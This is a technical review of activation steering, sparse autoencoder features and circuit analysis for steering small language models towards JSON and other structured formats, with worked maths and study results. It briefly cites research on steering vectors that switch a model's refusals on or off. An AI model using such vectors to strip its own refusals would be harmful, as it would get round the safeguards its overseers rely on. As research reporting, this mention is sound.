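# Activation steering and circuit analysis for changing the structured output of language models

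## What is structured output, and where in the model is it decided?

Structured output is text that must obey a formal grammar or schema because a program will read it. Language models produce a great deal of it, including JSON records, source code, database queries, formal proofs, and calls to external tools. Developers usually get such text by asking for it in the prompt, by training the model further on examples (fine-tuning), or by blocking at each step every token that the grammar forbids (constrained decoding). Researchers have also tried to change the output by altering the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. Activation steering adds a vector to these activations. In circuit analysis, researchers look for the parts of the network that produce a given piece of syntax so that they can strengthen, weaken or replace those parts. Both methods need access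 to the model's internals, so nearly all the experiments use models with openly published weights, most of them small.

### Four ways to succeed or fail

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, a standard from the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, defines six kinds of value. Four are simple values, namely strings, numbers, booleans and null. The other two can contain other values. They are arrays, which are lists, and objects, which are collections of name/value pairs.

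Suppose a user asks an assistant to book half an hour with Leo and Mia. The calendar program behind the assistant expects an object with two required fields: `attendees`, a list of strings, and `minutes`, a whole number. A right answer is

```
{"attendees": ["Leo", "Mia"], "minutes": 30}
```

and there are four quite different ways to miss it.

| What fails | Output | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Format choice | `I have booked half an hour with Leo and Mia.` | The answer is prose, not JSON |
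| Syntactic validity | `{"attendees": ["Leo", "Mia"}, "minutes": 30}` | A curly bracket closes the list, so the text does not parse |
| Schema conformance | `{"attendees": "Leo and Mia", "minutes": 30}` | It parses, but `attendees` is a string and not a list |
| Content correctness | `{"attendees": ["Leo", "Mia"], "minutes": 180}` | Form and fields are right, but the meeting lasts three hours |

Syntactic validity depends on format choice, and schema conformance depends on syntactic validity. Text has to be written as JSON before it can parse as JSON, and it has to parse before a schema can apply to it. Content correctness is separate, since a malformed object can still contain the right values.

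This happens often in small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave 1,000 short problems to each of three models with fewer than three billion parameters and asked in the prompt for JSON. The output satisfied the schema 61.5% of the time and contained the right answer 19.7% of the time, but only 12.0% of outputs did both. The results depended heavily on the task. On two-step arithmetic, the models found the right number in 32.2% of cases but put it in a usable object in only 3.3%. When the task was to say who holds a key after two swaps, 98.7% of the objects were valid and 29.0% were right. Judged only by how often the output parses, the models would seem far better at the key problem than at the arithmetic, although they got about as many answers right on each.

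The three-hour meeting in the table closely resembles a real result. Ray asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, under constrained decoding, for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The model returned a valid object with the correct date, time, attendee and topic but a duration of 180 minutes, an error no parser can catch.

Large models get the form of structured output right more often than its content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, then checked in turn whether each answer parsed, met the schema and matched the reference values. GPT-5.4, the top model overall, passed the schema check 99.3% of the time, but got only 79.8% of the values right and returned a wholly correct object in 46.9% of cases. Some of that gap comes from strict marking, which gives "United States" zero if the reference has "American". On a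 softer measure that credits overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scores 86.9%. The researchers work for a vendor whose own model ranks sixth, though rival models also show the gap between form and content. An intervention that makes ordinary JSON parse more often can therefore improve a model of GPT-5.4's class only slightly, but a small model much more.

### From tokens to logits

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is an item from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, a piece of a word or a run of punctuation. Formats differ widely in how many tokens they need for the same content. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) writes one order, for a pepperoni pizza with extra cheese, in six encodings that all decode to the same tree. For the Qwen models, the JSON version is 33 tokens long and the version in bare words is 7. Most of the 33 tokens are therefore format syntax, and the model has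 to get every one of them right.

The network behind nearly all current language models is the transformer. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, set out its steps in a form that suits this subject. For each token the model looks up a vector, the embedding. That vector starts the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its result. Each layer makes two kinds of addition:

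- An attention head compares the current position with the earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of information from them, and adds a vector computed from that mix. Heads are the only route by which information passes from one token to another.
- A feed-forward neuron has a fixed vector of its own. It computes a single number from the current state of the stream, multiplies its vector by that number, and adds the product.

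Heads and neurons are the model's components. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. These vectors make up the unembedding matrix, and each comparison gives a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the input, and repeats the process.

What makes intervention possible is that the stream is only ever added to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and show that a layer's attention output is itself a sum over separate heads. Write $\mathbf{e}$ for the embedding, $\mathbf{c}_k$ for the vector that component $k$ adds at the current position, and $\mathbf{u}_t$ for the unembedding vector of token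 $t$. Then

$$\text{logit}(t) = \Big(\mathbf{e} + \sum_k \mathbf{c}_k\Big)\cdot \mathbf{u}_t = \mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{u}_t + \sum_k \mathbf{c}_k\cdot\mathbf{u}_t .$$

The model's score for a closing bracket is a sum with one term for each component. CodeLlama-7b, a code model that Rai and colleagues study, has 1,024 attention heads and many times more neurons, but a researcher can compute each term separately and rank them.

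Before the unembedding, the model normalises the stream, rescaling it by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Analyses commonly omit this step from their equations, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does. The omission does little harm within a single prediction, because all the terms share the same factor and keep their relative sizes. It matters more when someone changes a component, because the factor changes too and the formula predicts the new logit only approximately.

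Only differences between logits affect the choice of token. If the logit for `]` is 2 higher than the logit for `}`, the softmax makes `]` about 7.4 times as likely ($e^2$), whatever the two values are. A component that adds 5 to both logits therefore leaves this ratio unchanged, even though its contribution to each is large.

### The logit lens

The unembedding is normally applied to the final residual stream, but it can multiply any vector of the same length. The logit lens applies it to a vector from inside the model to see which tokens score highest. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $\text{softmax}(\mathbf{z}W_U)$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is the vector and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. Applied to the residual stream halfway through the network, the logit lens shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers were skipped. In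 GPT-2, the early layers give nonsense or loose guesses, and the predictions move towards the final answer over the later layers.

For syntax, it is more useful to apply the lens to a single component. If a head's output at the end of the guest list projects strongly onto `]`, that head raises the logit for closing the list. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) calls this method direct logit attribution and extends it by splitting a head's contribution by source token. This is possible because the head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions. We can then measure how much of the head's contribution to the `]` logit came from the `[` that opened the list.

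The lens shows only direct effects. For example, a head in an early layer might mark the current position as "inside a list", and a head much later might read that mark and promote `]`. The lens would show the later head's effect but may show nothing intelligible for the early one, though the bracket depends on both. In some models, the lens also gives no sensible reading for most of the lower layers. A blank reading is therefore weak evidence that a component does not matter. To test whether it does, researchers remove the component's contribution (ablation) or replace it with its value from a run on a different input (activation patching), then observe how the output changes.

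### A lasting choice and a changing state

Writing the calendar object poses different problems at different tokens. The table shows the object as the model writes it, along with the brackets still open at each point.

| Text so far | Open brackets | What the next token settles |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | none | JSON or prose |
| `{` | `{` | Which field comes first |
| `{"attendees": ["Leo"` | `{` `[` | Another guest, or the end of the list |
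| `{"attendees": ["Leo", "Mia"` | `{` `[` | `]`, and on no account `}` |
| `{"attendees": ["Leo", "Mia"], "minutes": 30` | `{` | `}`, and on no account `]` |

In the third row, the grammar allows either a comma or a square bracket, and the right one depends on how many people the user named, so choosing this punctuation token is a decision about content. Elsewhere the schema leaves no choice. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) follows one object from Qwen3.5-2B, a record of a person. After the name "Maria", the schema allows only the next field name, `age`, with its punctuation. The model chose 27 of the record's 34 tokens, and the schema determined the other 7. The proportion would be different for another schema, but any object with fixed field names will contain some tokens that the schema determines.

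Format choice differs from all of these in that the model settles it at or very near the first token. An answer that opens with `{` is likely to continue as JSON, unlike one that opens with "I have". The model should then mostly keep to that format, because at every later position its attention heads can draw on both the request in the prompt and the opening bracket. This is an inference from the architecture, not an experimental result, and it has exceptions. For example, a model can complete a valid JSON object and then add a friendly sentence, which breaks a parser that expects only JSON.

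The right closing bracket, by contrast, depends on what is open at that moment. In the example, `]` is correct after "Mia" and wrong a few tokens later, after 30. In program code, the number of brackets matters as well as the kind. Rai and colleagues use lines such as `print(str(str(123`, which need three closing parentheses. The tokenizers of the models they tested have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model has to pick the token with the right number of parentheses.

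The two approaches meet this difference in different ways. Activation steering adds a vector $\mathbf{v}$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream while the model writes. Altering a component means, in the simplest case, multiplying its output $\mathbf{c}$ by a factor $\beta$. From the sum above, and leaving normalisation aside, their direct effects on the logit of token $t$ are

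$$\Delta_{\text{steer}} = \alpha\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}_t, \qquad \Delta_{\text{scale}} = (\beta-1)\,\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{u}_t .$$

The vector $\mathbf{v}$ and its direct push are the same at every position. That suits a preference for JSON over prose, which should hold throughout the output, but not the choice of brackets, because a constant push towards `]` helps after "Mia" and does harm after 30. The component's output $\mathbf{c}$ instead changes with the text. If a head already favours `]` inside a list and `}` outside it, doubling its output strengthens whichever bracket is due, without anyone having to specify which. Rai and colleagues give a similar reason for scaling components in the parenthesis task, which they call "position-sensitive" and without clear "steering directions".

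The argument covers only a steering vector's direct effects, but the vector also has indirect ones. Elhage and colleagues note that information added to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A vector added halfway up the network is therefore input to every layer above, and the heads and neurons there can respond to it differently at different positions. Given the formula, a fixed vector might still improve bracket matching, but only through components that already keep track of which brackets are open.

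## How is a direction for a format found and added?

To steer a model towards JSON, a researcher needs a vector that represents "answer in JSON", a layer at which to add it, and a strength. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) obtained all three from pairs of prompts, without training. They applied the method to about a dozen format instructions, including JSON, on four small instruction-tuned models: Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

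### From paired prompts to a direction

Each pair consists of the same request with and without the format instruction. For example, one version might ask for facts about Lionel Messi, and the other would add that the output must be valid JSON. The requests come from IFEval, a public test whose 541 prompts contain instructions that a program can check. Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the instructions and then attach each instruction to each bare request. After they removed combinations that also occur in the test prompts, about 450 examples per instruction remained for building the vector and for validation.

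The researcher runs the model on both versions and records its residual stream at the last token of each input. In a chat model, this token is usually the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model computes the first token of its answer at that position, so any information in the prompt that determines whether the answer starts as JSON or prose has to reach that position by the last layer.

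Write $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the activation on the plain version of request $i$ at some layer, and $\mathbf{x}_i^+$ for the activation on the version with the instruction. Over $N$ pairs, the direction at that layer is

$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{x}_i^{+} - \mathbf{x}_i\right).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{u}$ follows Stolfo and colleagues and denotes a steering direction here, not the unembedding vector of a token. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ is the difference in means, because averaging the differences is the same as subtracting the average plain activation from the average instructed one. Subtracting within a pair cancels what the request contributes to both activations, and averaging across pairs cancels much of what is specific to any single request. Dividing $\mathbf{v}$ by its length keeps only its direction,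 so the researcher can set the strength separately.

Here is a toy case with two requests and activations of two numbers, where a real model has thousands.

| | Plain | With instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | (3, 1) | (5, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Request B | (4, 0) | (5, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Mean | (3.5, 0.5) | (5, 2.5) | (1.5, 2) |

The mean difference has length 2.5, so $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$.

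The average is only useful if the individual differences are similar. Stolfo and colleagues plotted a two-dimensional projection of them for Phi-3 at layer 20. The JSON differences form a cluster well apart from those for other instructions, but such plots distort distances, so this is suggestive at best. The differences for an instruction to end the answer with a particular sentence are scattered. That sentence changes from prompt to prompt, and averaging over prompts probably loses it. The same should apply to schemas. A vector averaged over requests with no schema in common may encode "write JSON", but it cannot encode the field names `attendees` and `minutes`.

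The method needs little data. Stolfo and colleagues used only 20 requests for each vector that makes a model include a given word. They also kept pairs in which the model had ignored the instruction. They suggest that filtering these out might give better vectors, though it would require checking every answer.

### Which texts give the best vectors

Stolfo and colleagues read the activations before the model begins its answer. Another method, often used for styles and personas, is to average the activations over the tokens of finished examples of the wanted output. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, July 2026) compares the options. It varies only the text and the token positions from which the activations are taken, and keeps the way of adding the vector fixed.

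Their models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, all instruction-tuned. The 20 targets included mentioning coffee, writing with many emoji, refusing every question and talking nonsense. An output counted as a success if another language model judged that it showed the target and was still readable, and these judgements agreed with independent labels 87% of the time. Averaged over the three models, the success rates were:

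| Source text | Activation at the last token | Mean over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Each figure is the best result over a grid of layers and strengths, which inflates all of them. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and tested on another, the direction taken from the last token of the prompt still beat the direction averaged over answer text by 20 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model.

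So the text that visibly contains the behaviour gives the worst vectors. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the useful activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour. On 16 tasks with short answers, such as giving the antonym of a word, vectors read just before the answer worked far better than vectors averaged over text that included it. In these tasks, the model has nothing left to do after it answers. With styles, activations from before and during the behaviour are harder to separate, because a model halfway through an emoji-filled reply is also about to write more emoji. This would explain why the prompt-and-answer average scored decently. Success fell by 8 to 22 points when Ye and colleagues took those averaged vectors and removed the direction they had found just before the answer.

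None of the targets was a structured format. JSON looks more like the emoji case than the antonym case, since a model that has opened an object must keep writing JSON until it closes it. Averages over JSON text might therefore steer better than the bottom row suggests, but this would need to be tested.

An activation read just before the answer reflects the question and the chat formatting as well as the target behaviour. Ye and colleagues removed these other influences by subtracting the activation from a matched prompt that ends in the same question and the same opening words of an answer, but lacks the instruction and the examples. With plain averaging, this raised success on Gemma 2 9B to 86.3%, compared with 60.1% when they subtracted ordinary neutral prompts and 28.8% when they subtracted nothing. The other two models also improved. Stolfo and colleagues' subtraction has much the same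 effect, because both prompts in each of their pairs contain the same request.

### What the JSON vector promotes

Before steering with a vector, a researcher can use the logit lens to see which tokens it promotes. For the JSON vector from layer 18 of Phi-3, Stolfo and colleagues list four top tokens: a square bracket followed by a curly one, the word "json", a backtick followed by a curly bracket, and "JSON". Two of these name the format, and the other two are ways to begin writing it. The backtick may come from the wording of IFEval's instruction, which allows the model to wrap its JSON in Markdown code backticks. A parser that accepts only bare JSON would reject output wrapped this way.

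The lens can show that a vector would do the opposite of what was intended. Stolfo and colleagues built vectors from instructions not to use a given word, and found that many of them promoted that word. The vector for avoiding "fish", for example, had "fish" at the top of its list. Subtracting the vector for including the word worked better. To stop a model from writing JSON, it would probably be better to subtract a vector built from requests for JSON than to add one built from requests to avoid it.

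A vector's list of tokens is not proof of whether the vector will steer a model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) study vectors that make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. One of their vectors for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 3B gave no intelligible tokens, although both changed the models' behaviour. To steer Phi-3 towards JSON, Stolfo and colleagues used a vector from layer 6, which their selection procedure picked, rather than the layer-18 vector whose tokens look so apt.

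### Setting the strength

For formats, Stolfo and colleagues derive the strength from the same pairs of prompts. They first measure how far the activations on instructed inputs extend along $\mathbf{u}$, on average:

$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{x}_i^{+}\cdot\mathbf{u}.$$

In the toy case the two instructed activations have projections of 4.6 and 5.4, so $\bar{z} = 5$. For a new activation $\mathbf{x}'$, the strength $c$ is whatever is missing from that target, and the model continues with the sum $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$:

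$$c = \bar{z} - \mathbf{x}'\cdot\mathbf{u}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x}' + c\,\mathbf{u}.$$

Suppose a new prompt without the instruction gives the activation $(2, 1)$. Its projection is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$, so $c = 3$. Adding $3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4)$ gives $(3.8, 3.4)$, whose projection is $2.28 + 2.72 = 5$. The part of the activation at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$ does not change.

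The formula can also lower a projection that is too high. An activation of $(6, 3)$ has projection 6, so $c$ is $-1$ and the new activation is $(5.4, 2.2)$, again with projection 5. A constant strength of 3 would have raised the projection to 9, far beyond anything in the instructed examples. The paper is not quite consistent about whether $c$ changes during generation. Its formula computes $c$ afresh at each token position, but Stolfo and colleagues describe the weight as fixed throughout generation when they discuss limitations.

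If $c$ is recomputed at each token, the push varies but the resulting projection is always the same. This doesn't help the model choose between `]` and `}`, and it may do some harm, because it would erase any information about open brackets that lay along $\mathbf{u}$. The target projection also comes only from the end of the prompt, but the method imposes it at every position, including the middle of a name or a number. Stolfo and colleagues steer at every position because models tend to drift from their instructions as an answer gets longer. Ye and colleagues add their vectors only to the tokens the model generates, not to the prompt.

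Other kinds of instruction needed more trial and error. For instructions to include a word, the formula sometimes set the strength too low, especially on Gemma 2 2B, so Stolfo and colleagues searched over larger values. They suspect the cause is the averaging, which includes prompts where the model had not followed the instruction. Brevity has no single target length, so they tried several strengths. As the strength rose from 0 to 40, the plot Phi-3 wrote for one film shrank from 324 words to 23. An answer is either in JSON or not, so for a format, matching the level of real instructed prompts is a reasonable way to pick one value.

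The strength at which a direction is added is still chosen by rule of thumb. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyzes strength mathematically for difference-in-means vectors and describes current practice as "largely heuristic". It recommends finding the strength at which the model visibly breaks down, for example because it puts nearly all probability on a few tokens or stops responding to the prompt, and searching only below that point.

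### Choosing the layer

The researcher adds the vector at a single layer, and which layer they choose matters a lot. In *TopoSteer* (2026), a difference-in-means vector had almost no effect in the early layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, improved results at layer 15, and made them worse at some other layers.

Stolfo and colleagues choose the layer by trial. They steer at a range of layers, using eight validation examples for each instruction, and count how often the output follows the instruction. They also use GPT-2, a small older model, to compute each output's perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is to predict. Very low perplexity can reveal damaged text, because a model steered too strongly tends to repeat itself, and repetition is easy to predict. With an instruction to put a title in angle brackets, for instance, some steered outputs degenerated into strings of `<`.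 For format instructions, they reject a layer if even one output has a perplexity below 2.5. They then choose the most accurate of the remaining layers, or the earliest if there is a tie. If none of these beats the unsteered model, they do not steer.

For JSON the procedure chose these layers:

| Model | No JSON instruction in the prompt | JSON instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | none | 6 |
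| Gemma 2 2B | none | 13 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | none |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 10 |

In half of the cases, no layer qualified. Without a written instruction, only Mistral 7B had a usable layer. On Gemma 2 2B with the instruction, steering at later layers reduced both accuracy and fluency.

There are reasons to treat the exact numbers with caution. With eight examples, one changed answer moves the accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Validation also limited outputs to 384 tokens, and a JSON object cut off by that limit will not parse, so the test may have been harder on JSON than on formats such as lowercase text. The perplexity check also suits prose better than data. A long list of records with the same field names is predictable but correct, and a missing bracket hardly affects perplexity. A parser would be a more natural check for structured output.

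Trying out layers takes time, especially when steering at several layers at once, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. *TopoSteer* proposes ranking layers without any steering runs. It scores each layer by the geometry of the differences between contrasting activations, roughly by how far apart the points lie when they are linked into a single cluster. The method needs only the activations already collected to build the vector.

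It is less clear how later layers use an added vector. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) notes that the vector changes how attention heads select earlier tokens, what they copy from those tokens, and what the feed-forward layers receive. Cheng and colleagues found that a refusal vector works mainly through what the heads copy. Across three models, holding the heads' selection of tokens at its unsteered state reduced the effect by 8.83% on average, while holding the copied content at its unsteered state reduced it by 64%. Feed-forward layers also mattered, and *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that a reasoning vector at the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B bypassed attention almost entirely. Neither the refusal study nor the reasoning study tested a vector for a format.

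### Directions from sparse autoencoders

Difference in means yields one direction for one contrast that the researcher has thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a large stock of directions that somebody then has to label. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few items from a long list. The items are called features. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, an encoder computes a number $z_j$ for each feature, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as

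$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j ,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the fixed vector of feature $j$ and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the number of active features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 features, of which around ten are active on a typical token.

The SAE's features are unlabelled, so the first step is to find one for the wanted behaviour. Ye and colleagues run the SAE on their source prompts, keep the features that are active across the whole batch, and try each one's vector in turn. Jørgensen and Hansen start from posts that users have tagged on question-and-answer sites. For each feature and tag, they measure how well the feature's activity predicts the tag. They drop rare tags and keep the 50 best matches. Labels of this kind would be easy to produce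 for formats, since a parser can separate JSON from other text.

However, a feature that detects JSON may not cause the model to produce it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to the input from features that affect the output, and recommends choosing features by their effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen used a similar score as an extra filter, but found that it improved their results only modestly. Their targets were topics such as baseball, and a feature that responds to a topic may well also promote it. It is an open question whether the same is true of punctuation.

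There are two ways to steer with the chosen feature $f$. *SAIF* (2025), which applies SAEs to instruction following, adds a multiple of its vector, $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_f$. Jørgensen and Hansen instead clamp the feature. They set $z_f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, rebuild the activation, and add back the error $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, so that whatever the SAE failed to capture is not lost. Since the decoder is a plain sum, everything except the clamped feature cancels:

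$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} + (\alpha - z_f)\,\mathbf{d}_f + (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) = \mathbf{x} + (\alpha - z_f)\,\mathbf{d}_f .$$

Like Stolfo and colleagues' rule, clamping adds a direction multiplied by the difference between the target and the current value. If the feature has an activation of 40 and the target is 100, clamping adds $60\,\mathbf{d}_f$. If the feature is inactive, it adds $100\,\mathbf{d}_f$. The two methods get the direction from different sources, and clamping takes the current value from the SAE's encoder instead of a projection.

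Researchers still have to search for the target value. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575 and chose one for each feature, whereas earlier tests on the same benchmark had used a single value for all features. With well-chosen features, their steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but worse than asking for the topic in the prompt. The method also requires an SAE trained for the model. Ye and colleagues found no suitable one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so they left SAE features out of their tests on that model.

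## Can an added direction make a model answer in a given format?

Stolfo and colleagues obtained a vector for each format instruction, then tested whether adding it changes what a model writes. They used the 163 IFEval prompts that concern the form of the answer. These contain 13 kinds of instruction, such as writing in JSON, wrapping the answer in quotation marks, using only lowercase letters or avoiding commas. One of the 13, answering in a particular language, is only loosely a matter of format. The four models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

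Each model answered the prompts with and without the written instruction, and with and without steering. IFEval's script, on its more lenient setting, checked whether each answer was in the requested format.

### Results on IFEval

Without a written instruction, the unsteered models met the format about 10% of the time by accident, such as when an answer happened to contain no commas. Steering raised the rate to about 30%, a statistically significant gain on all four models. With the instruction in the prompt, the unsteered models met the format between 60% and 90% of the time. Steering noticeably helped two of them, but Stolfo and colleagues mark only Phi-3's gain as significant.

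The 30% is an average over very different cases. Validation had found a usable layer for only seven or eight of the 12 non-language instructions, depending on the model. For the others, the "steered" answer is the model's ordinary answer. Steering worked best for letter case. On Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, steering alone produced the right case more often than the written instruction did.

JSON contributed little to the overall gain. Only Mistral 7B had a usable JSON layer in this setting, so none of the gain on the other three models comes from JSON. Stolfo and colleagues show the JSON results in a bar chart without giving figures. The sample is also small, with 163 prompts across 13 kinds of instruction, or only about a dozen per kind. The experiment is weak evidence about JSON, though it is decent evidence that some formats have usable directions.

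Their example of a success shows what steering for JSON would look like. The request is for a rubric for reviewing a software engineer's performance, with no mention of format, and the steered model answers with a JSON object containing fields such as `code_quality` and `readability`. The model made up those field names, since the vector doesn't contain a schema.

Stolfo and colleagues also took vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and added them to the base versions, which have not been instruction-tuned. Adherence to the format instructions rose, whether or not the prompt included them. On the 2B model, the tuned model's vectors worked better than vectors computed from the base model. One possible reason is that tuning gives a model a clearer internal record of its instructions, so the difference between prompts with and without the instruction is cleaner. The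 results pool all the format instructions, so they don't show whether the JSON vector transfers.

### The cost in response quality

To measure the quality of the steered responses, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write five yes/no questions about each request, such as whether an essay on Martin Van Buren's presidency covers the political climate. GPT-4o then answered these questions for each response, and the quality score is the share of "yes" answers. GPT-4o saw only the request, without the format instruction.

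On average, steering lowered the quality score by at most about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss was generally smaller when the prompt already contained the instruction. A written instruction without steering lowered quality by a similar amount, so much of the loss may come from the format rather than from steering. For example, a full answer is harder to write without commas, whether the model avoids them because of steering or because of an instruction.

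A few answers were much worse than the average. When Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3 towards capital letters, a story about a film villain ended in a numbered list that repeated the same two sentences about redemption, and its score fell from 1 to 0.4. In another answer, the steered model listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the thirteen colonies, and the score fell from 0.8 to 0. These examples come from the ten worst outputs, and they report that such failures were rare. For structured output, the factual errors matter more than the repetition, because a loop is easy to detect but a parser would accept a list of thirteen colonies with three wrong names.

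### A vector compared with SAE features

A year later, *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) tested JSON steering on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a model on which Stolfo and colleagues had found no layer where steering produced JSON without an instruction. Xie steered only at layer 31, with no format instruction in the prompts, and got JSON almost every time. The study used 409 requests, half to find the directions and a fifth, about 82, for the test.

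| What Xie added | Share of answers counted as JSON |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 97.6% |
| The word "JSON" at the end of the prompt | 67.1% |
| SAE feature 5340 | 43.9% |
| SAE feature 720 | 25.6% |
| SAE feature 7211 | 0% |

To choose the features, Xie listed the five most active at the last token of prompts with the JSON instruction and the five most active without it. Features 1828 and 717 were on both lists. They also appeared for most of the other instructions, and steering with them achieved nothing. Xie removed them, which left the three features in the table.

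How active a feature was did not reliably predict its effect. Features 720 and 7211 were almost equally active on the instructed prompts, but one produced JSON in a quarter of cases and the other never did. The features' descriptions, which GPT-4o mini wrote for a public catalogue, are not much more helpful. The description of 5340 mentions JSON-related code, which fits. But Xie gives 7211 a description that is listed for 717 in other tables in the paper, so it is unclear what 7211 responds to. The two features that worked best for lowercase text have descriptions about audio production and punctuation.

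The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAE. Xie used the same strength for every feature on these tasks, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen had got good results by choosing a strength for each feature. Xie also steered with only one feature at a time, and suggests that combining several JSON features might work better. So 43.9% is probably not the best result that SAE features can give on this model.

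Xie reports that every answer steered with the difference in means began with "fastjson", the name of a Java library for handling JSON. A program that expects bare JSON would reject all of these answers, because the extra word makes them invalid. The check used to calculate the 97.6% must therefore have accepted answers that began with this word.

The odd first word, "fastjson", allows a test of whether the vector only makes the model begin with a JSON-like word, which could be enough to settle the format. Something like this happened in Xie's experiments on arithmetic problems. The vector made the base version of Gemma 2 9B begin its answers with "First", and the model then solved 58.7% of the problems in one benchmark, against 58.2% when Xie put "First" in the prompt instead. For JSON, putting "fastjson" in the prompt worked less well than the vector, so the JSON vector seems to do more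 than produce the first word.

Steering the same model failed for Stolfo and colleagues but worked nearly every time for Xie. Stolfo and colleagues add only enough of the direction to reach the average for prompts that include the instruction, while Xie appears to add twice the whole average difference, which is much stronger steering. Stolfo and colleagues' small validation test may also have ruled out layers that would have worked. Strong steering could explain both Xie's high success rate and the strange first word, but neither study varied these choices one at a time.

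### When the system and the user disagree

Many chat models receive two sets of instructions. An application's developer writes a system message, which applies to the whole conversation, and the user writes the requests. These can conflict, for example when the system message asks for JSON because the developer's program needs it, and the user then asks for an explanation in plain English.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, built 41 such conflicts and ran each in both directions, swapping the two sides' demands. Of the eight models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, while the most compliant model followed it in 96%. They chose the Llama model for their steering experiment because any improvement would have to overcome its strong tendency not to follow the system message.

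Balp-Straffon and colleagues used four of the conflicts: JSON against plain text, bulleted against numbered lists, past against present tense, and opening with "Hello" against opening with "Greetings". Testing each conflict both ways gave eight cases, and each setting produced 96 answers per case. For each conflict, they trained a linear classifier to predict, from the activation at the last token of the prompt, whether the model was about to follow the system or the user. They used the classifier's weights as a direction, rather than a difference in means, and added the average of the four directions at layer 12.

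At the best strength, the model followed the system in 53.0% of usable answers, compared with 13.2% without steering. None of the four directions came close by itself. At a somewhat lower strength, the average of the four directions reached 39.5%, while the direction from the JSON conflict alone reached 11.3% over all four conflicts, slightly less than without steering.

Unlike a JSON vector, this vector is meant to make the model obey the system message, which may call for JSON in one prompt and prose in another. A fixed vector can do that only if later layers combine it with the system message's instruction. This seems to have happened for lists and opening words, where the steered model followed the system message more than 65% of the time, even when the system and user demands were swapped. It did not happen for JSON. When the system message forbade JSON and the user wanted it, the steered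 model obeyed the system message in 85% of cases, but when the system message demanded JSON, the rate stayed near zero. On this evidence, the vector might just push the model away from JSON, regardless of whether the system or the user asks for it. Steering therefore did not help in the case that matters to a developer who needs JSON from a model that tends not to produce it.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also found that a direction that predicts well can steer poorly. On the four conflicts, one type of classifier separated the two outcomes better than any other at layer 12, but steering with its direction raised obedience to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition.

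### What an automatic checker can miss

In one of this study's settings, 98.3% of the answers were repetition loops, yet the checkers counted 27.6% of the answers as following the system, about twice the unsteered rate. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore added a rule-based filter and calculated obedience only among the answers that passed it, which is how they arrived at 53.0%.

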